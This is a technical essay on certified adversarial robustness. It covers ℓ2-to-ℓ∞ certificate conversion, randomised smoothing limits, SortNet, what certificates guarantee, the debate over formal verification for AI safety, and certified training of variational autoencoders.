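### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees in ℓ∞

If each of d pixel values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

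| Picture | Numbers per picture | ℓ∞ radius from ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ∞ radius from ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 4.6/255 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet64 | 12,288 | 0.32/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 0.66/255 | 1.52 |

Neither Lipschitz paper specifies its pixel scaling, and the LipNeXt paper doesn't give its ImageNet image size. Writing a radius as 36/255 suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the networks rescale the pixels further and the radius applies to the rescaled values, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radii change in proportion.

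On these assumptions, LipNeXt's certificates on ImageNet don't reach an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the smallest that the IBP methods use on colour pictures. Pixel values in ordinary image files change in whole steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.66/255 can't change such a file. The ℓ2 certificate still covers many changes that these files can store. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change up to 65,025 of the 150,528 values by one step each, or change a single value from 0 to 255. At 36/255, the attacker can change up to 1,296 values by one step each.

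Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one is just as unfavourable, so neither kind is stronger in general. An ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value.

Randomised smoothing reaches an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on full-size pictures. This requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and the deeper rRCM certifies 32.6% of its 500 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0. At least that share is therefore certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, if rRCM uses full-size pictures and the same pixel scale. This is more than double the 14% that CC-Dist certifies on ImageNet64 at the same ℓ∞ radius, though CC-Dist's certificates are deterministic. Converting ℓ2 guarantees in this way is an established method. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Yang and colleagues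 used it to achieve state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates.

### Why smoothing weakens at larger ℓ∞ radii

An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on full-size ImageNet corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. To certify that radius, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label.

Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance at least proportional to dε² on 99% of the pixels. The standard deviation must therefore grow at least in proportion to √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes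 that Gaussian noise is close to optimal in how its certificates scale with d.

However, classifiers can also tolerate more noise at higher resolution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that Cohen and colleagues, whose 2019 paper established the Gaussian method, proposed using more noise on larger images. If an image is merely enlarged, a classifier can average neighbouring pixels, and the extra noise it can tolerate exactly offsets the growth of √d. So the results of Blum and colleagues don't imply that the ℓ∞ radius must shrink whenever resolution rises. The difficulty is greatest when the class depends on fine detail that averaging would remove.

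### SortNet: a Lipschitz network for ℓ∞

A Lipschitz network could avoid the conversion by limiting its constant in the ℓ∞ norm directly, but this works badly with ordinary layers. A neuron that computes a weighted sum has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. Suppose such a neuron has to detect whether any of its d inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. With equal weights of 1/d, switching on one input changes the sum by only 1/d, and unequal weights would make some inputs count even less.

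*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) proved that depth doesn't solve this problem. Even on a task as simple as a logical "or" of d inputs, a standard network with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 in every layer can't certify every point at a radius above 1/(2d), while the best possible classifier has a radius of 1/2. The maximum of the inputs would solve the task, since it is 0 when every input is off and 1 when any input is on, and it never changes by more than the largest change to an input. Standard Lipschitz networks can't approximate the maximum well, whatever their size.

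SortNet therefore builds sorting into its neurons. Each neuron shifts its inputs by learned amounts, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and adds them up with fixed weights that shrink by a constant factor from one position to the next. If each input changes by at most ε, each sorted value also changes by at most ε, and so does the output, because the weights add up to at most 1. With all the weight on the first position, the neuron computes a maximum. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so training uses a random estimate that is correct on average.

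Certification requires no verifier. The highest logit can fall by at most ε while another rises by at most ε, so the safe radius is half the difference between the two highest logits. The table compares SortNet with two ReLU methods, using scores that Melis and colleagues compiled. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
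|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than that of AD-CERT, the best ReLU method in that comparison, and its standard accuracy is also slightly higher. At the two smaller radii, it scores close to plain IBP. Newer ReLU methods probably do better there because they rely heavily on branch and bound, whereas SortNet has to certify every image with one constant that holds for all inputs.

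Zhang and colleagues also trained SortNet on a variant of ImageNet and report beating the previous best result with 22 times less training time, so computation was not the main obstacle there. But SortNet's weak result on TinyImageNet gives little reason to expect high certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet.

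## What was certified training expected to do for AI safety, and what does a certificate cover?

The DeepMind researchers who trained networks with IBP in 2018 treated image classifiers as a test case for a broader goal, which was to make machine learning systems meet specifications. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a blog post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues from 28 March 2019, explains that goal. (MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* gives the post's title at the time as "Towards Robust and Verified AI".) A specification is a relation that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. It might require the same answer under small changes to a picture, or predictions that obey the laws of physics.

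Kohli and colleagues asked researchers to search efficiently for inputs that violate a specification, train networks that satisfy it, and prove that they do. In their opening example, a network classified a sloth as a racing car after each pixel changed by at most 0.0078. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is 2/255, the smaller of the two usual radii on CIFAR-10. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kohli about this work, explained that testing on typical inputs isn't enough because a single mistake by a future autonomous system may have very large consequences. Even a small probability of failure therefore becomes unacceptable.

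### Hopes and forecasts

Kohli and colleagues were optimistic about IBP, which was fast and had lowered the provable error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 "contrary to prior belief". They expected the next advances to come from tighter bounds and more complex specifications. So far, training with tighter bounds has mostly been disappointing, as the experiments with CROWN and CAP showed.

But they didn't forecast when the method would scale or to what size of network, and they admitted that formal verification did not easily scale to modern deep learning. They mentioned reaching larger systems only once, saying that if AI could help evaluate and verify other AI, the process might keep up as systems grew. The early papers by Mirman et al. and Gowal et al. aimed more narrowly to make networks easy to verify.

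*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the adversarial examples blog cleverhans, makes a firmer prediction. It calls a guarantee about which inputs a system handles correctly central to the future of machine learning under attack, and predicts that this guarantee will "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", but does not say when. In 2021, the abstract of a talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, on joint work with DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team, still described verification that is both tight and scalable as a challenge. The failure to reach full-size ImageNet with interval bounds therefore falls short of a research aim, but these researchers had not promised success.

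### What one certificate guarantees

A certificate covers one network, one picture and one radius ε. It proves that the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of that picture.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call this property local robustness in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. It doesn't depend on the correct label. A network that labels every picture "frog" is locally robust at every picture and every radius, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network has no class for bicycles, so it has to put a picture of a bicycle in one of its ten classes, and a verifier may well certify that choice.

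Certified accuracy avoids part of this problem by counting only correct answers, which is possible because test images have labels. AD-CERT's scores on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 divide the 10,000 test images as follows.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a certificate | 6,508 |
| Correct and withstands AutoAttack, but no certificate | 331 |
| Correct, but AutoAttack changes the answer | 1,082 |
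| Wrong without any attack | 2,079 |

More than a third of the images, 3,492, therefore have no useful certificate. A better verifier wouldn't help with most of these, because the network already misclassifies them or an attack can make it misclassify them.

In use, images arrive without labels, so nobody can tell which certified answers are correct. The published scores don't show how many of the 2,079 misclassified images would receive a certificate for the wrong class. If all of them did, only 76% of the certified answers would be right. The true share is probably higher, because in work that Mangal and colleagues cite, robustly trained models tended to be more accurate at the points where they were locally robust.

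Mangal and colleagues also worked out what certified accuracy guarantees for new pictures. Suppose pictures with different labels always differ by at least 2ε, and a change within ε never alters the correct label. Then the network's expected accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy on pictures from the same source, whatever an attacker does within ε. A finite test set only estimates that certified accuracy. With 10,000 randomly drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality turns AD-CERT's 65.08% into a guarantee of about 63.9% at 95% confidence. This calculation requires that nobody tuned the network on those images, and published scores in this field rarely meet that condition. The guarantee also does not cover pictures from a different camera or country.

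### Changes outside the ball

Brightening every pixel of a picture by 3/255 moves it outside the ball of radius 2/255, although few people would notice the difference. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost their full range. Attackers in the physical world also tend to change a few pixels a lot. Mangal and colleagues list examples including eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

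Researchers can certify robustness to some of these changes separately. A rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can bound the network's output over an interval of angles instead of a ball of pixel values. Each certificate covers only the family of changes specified in advance. Mangal and colleagues argue that no formula can capture every change that leaves a picture's meaning intact. A second network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

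Language models make it harder to specify what a certificate should cover. Mangal and colleagues describe attacks that make a chatbot produce harmful content by appending a string of gibberish to a request. A certificate against such attacks would need definitions of the strings an attacker may add and of harmful content. Kohli and colleagues had already warned that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and hoped that systems could learn specifications from human feedback.

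The ball can also assume too strong an attacker. It allows a different change for every picture, which requires time and full control of the input. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, consider an attacker who has to use one fixed change on all pictures. Their method, CITRUS, finds an adversarial change for each picture in a batch. It then trains the network on each picture using only the changes found for the other pictures, with a small SABR-style box around each altered picture. Standard accuracy was up to 10.3% higher than with ordinary certified training, so some of the accuracy lost in ordinary certified training comes from defending against an attacker who may not exist. In one comparison, CITRUS reached 35.62% certified accuracy against the weaker attacker, while adversarial training for the same threat reached 1.51%.

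### Does a certificate make a system secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen et al., 2025) argues that significant challenges must be resolved before certified robustness can be meaningfully deployed in real applications. The gaps it identifies include a lack of clear criteria for practitioners and a paradox it calls "detection without distinction".

Neither a successful nor a failed certification shows whether somebody has altered a picture. When certification fails, the picture may be an attack, an ordinary picture close to the boundary between two classes, or one on which the verifier ran out of time.

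Mangal and colleagues, writing two years earlier, partly answer this last point by arguing that a user may not need to know. If an attacker has altered a picture by up to ε, and the verifier certifies the network at the altered picture x′, then the original lies within ε of x′. The network therefore gives both pictures the same answer, and the attack fails. They propose running the verifier on every incoming picture, accepting certified answers, and rejecting the others or passing them to a person.

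This protects accepted answers but doesn't ensure that the system keeps answering. An attacker can move a certified picture towards the edge of its ball. The network's answer stays the same, but the ball around the altered picture may cross the decision boundary, in which case the system rejects the picture. To rule that out, the network would have to be robust out to 2ε from the original picture. For a system that certifies at 2/255, that distance is 4/255, and certified accuracy at 2/255 doesn't measure robustness that far out.

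Checking every picture also has to be fast, but the progress described earlier has made it slower. At 2/255, nearly all of MTL-IBP's certificates come from slower verifiers such as branch and bound, which can take minutes on a hard image. Interval bounds alone produce nearly all of a plain IBP network's certificates, and SortNet needs only a single pass. The older or simpler methods are therefore better for a system that must decide at once. Mangal and colleagues, some of whom had developed Lipschitz certificates themselves, likewise favour training with fast Lipschitz bounds.

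They defend the pixel ball as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses, and see certification as a way to end the cycle in which each new defence lasts until someone finds a better attack. The argument is sound for attacks within the ball. It is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' position, since a system can meet a minimal requirement and still be insecure.

Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the application. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained EDAC network is more accurate than AD-CERT both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. AD-CERT is the better choice only for someone who needs the proof itself or expects attacks much stronger than AutoAttack. That may help explain why, as Mangal and colleagues observe, practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and few have adopted certified defences.

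### Proofs for AI systems in general

The same disagreement extends to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal safety guarantees for such systems, which would rest on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise specification of what counts as safe. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further and suggests outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Because networks are difficult to verify, he describes extracting the algorithm a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving the code correct. His example is a toy network that adds numbers.

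In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only errors in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the total risk to software, so even flawless software would leave about 80% of the risk.

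He also doesn't expect adequate models of the world soon. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a valid proof, users would still have to establish that the machine or remote chatbot they are using is the one in the proof.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he demands more than the proposals need, since they concern narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a DNA synthesiser to make something harmful. The objection has some force, because a designer can often choose a property that is easier to prove. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim" for it.

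Certified training is relevant to this dispute because it already produces proofs about neural networks. It avoids the problem of modelling the world, since its specification concerns only a network's numerical inputs and outputs. A certificate for a traffic-sign classifier would cover small errors in the pixel values, but not a muddy lens or what the car does after recognising the sign. Dickson's question about identity also applies, because someone who uses a classifier over the internet can't check that the provider runs the certified weights. Scale is also a concern, since even this simple specification has been hard to prove for image networks much larger than CNN7.

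### Small systems with a precise specification

Proofs are more useful when the network is small and the numbers themselves matter. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft networks of this kind, though they did so after training. In *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used bounds in training variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder turns an input into a bell curve for each of a few dozen hidden variables. The network draws a random value from each curve, and a decoder turns these values into the output.

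Because of the random draw, even a fixed input has many possible outputs. The new method, CIVET, therefore computes an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

1. Pass the ball of inputs through the encoder with IBP. This gives a range for the mean and the standard deviation of every bell curve.
2. For each hidden variable, find an interval that is wide enough for all the curves in that range. Together the intervals form a box that contains the random draw with at least the chosen probability.
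3. Pass the box through the decoder with IBP, and train both halves to reduce the largest possible error.

Suppose there is one hidden variable, with a mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The interval from −1 to 1 then contains the draw with a probability of at least 95%, whichever input in the ball the attacker chose. The decoder's largest error on that interval therefore bounds the error at least 95% of the time. With 50 hidden variables, each interval has to contain its draw with a probability of about 99.9% to keep the overall probability at 95%, so the intervals become wider.

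Xu and colleagues tested CIVET on FIRE, a VAE that predicts the radio channel from a base station to a phone, so that the phone doesn't have to measure it and report back. Its encoder and decoder have seven layers each, with 50 hidden variables between them. The data are 10,000 measurements from a space of 10 by 7 metres. The attacker may change the input by up to 25% of its average amplitude. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the prediction in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 10 decibels means a ratio ten times as high.

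| Training | No attack | Under a radio attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.79 | 10.16 | −2.35 |
| Adversarial | 17.40 | 14.09 | 3.17 |
| CIVET | 15.82 | 15.43 | 13.88 |

Training with CIVET lowers performance by about two decibels when there is no attack, but the network still does better than conventional methods without machine learning. It guarantees at least 13.88 decibels, whereas the ordinary network's certificate does not rule out noise stronger than the signal. The attack column is less reliable than the certified one, because the same attack did more damage to the ordinary network, reducing it to 5.35 decibels, when it could change the input by only 15%. An attacker with more freedom should do at least as much damage.

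On images, the results resemble those for classifiers. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIVET's certified error was 0.0153, compared with 0.0760 for adversarial training and 0.2098 for ordinary training. Without an attack, its error was 0.0062, about 50% higher than the ordinary network's 0.0041. The adversarially trained network did better than CIVET's under one of the two attacks. These networks were also small, with three convolutional layers and one linear layer in each half. CIVET took 296 minutes to train, compared with 45 for ordinary training, mainly because it passes three boxes of different sizes through the decoder. With a single box, training took 86 minutes and the certified error rose to 0.0219.
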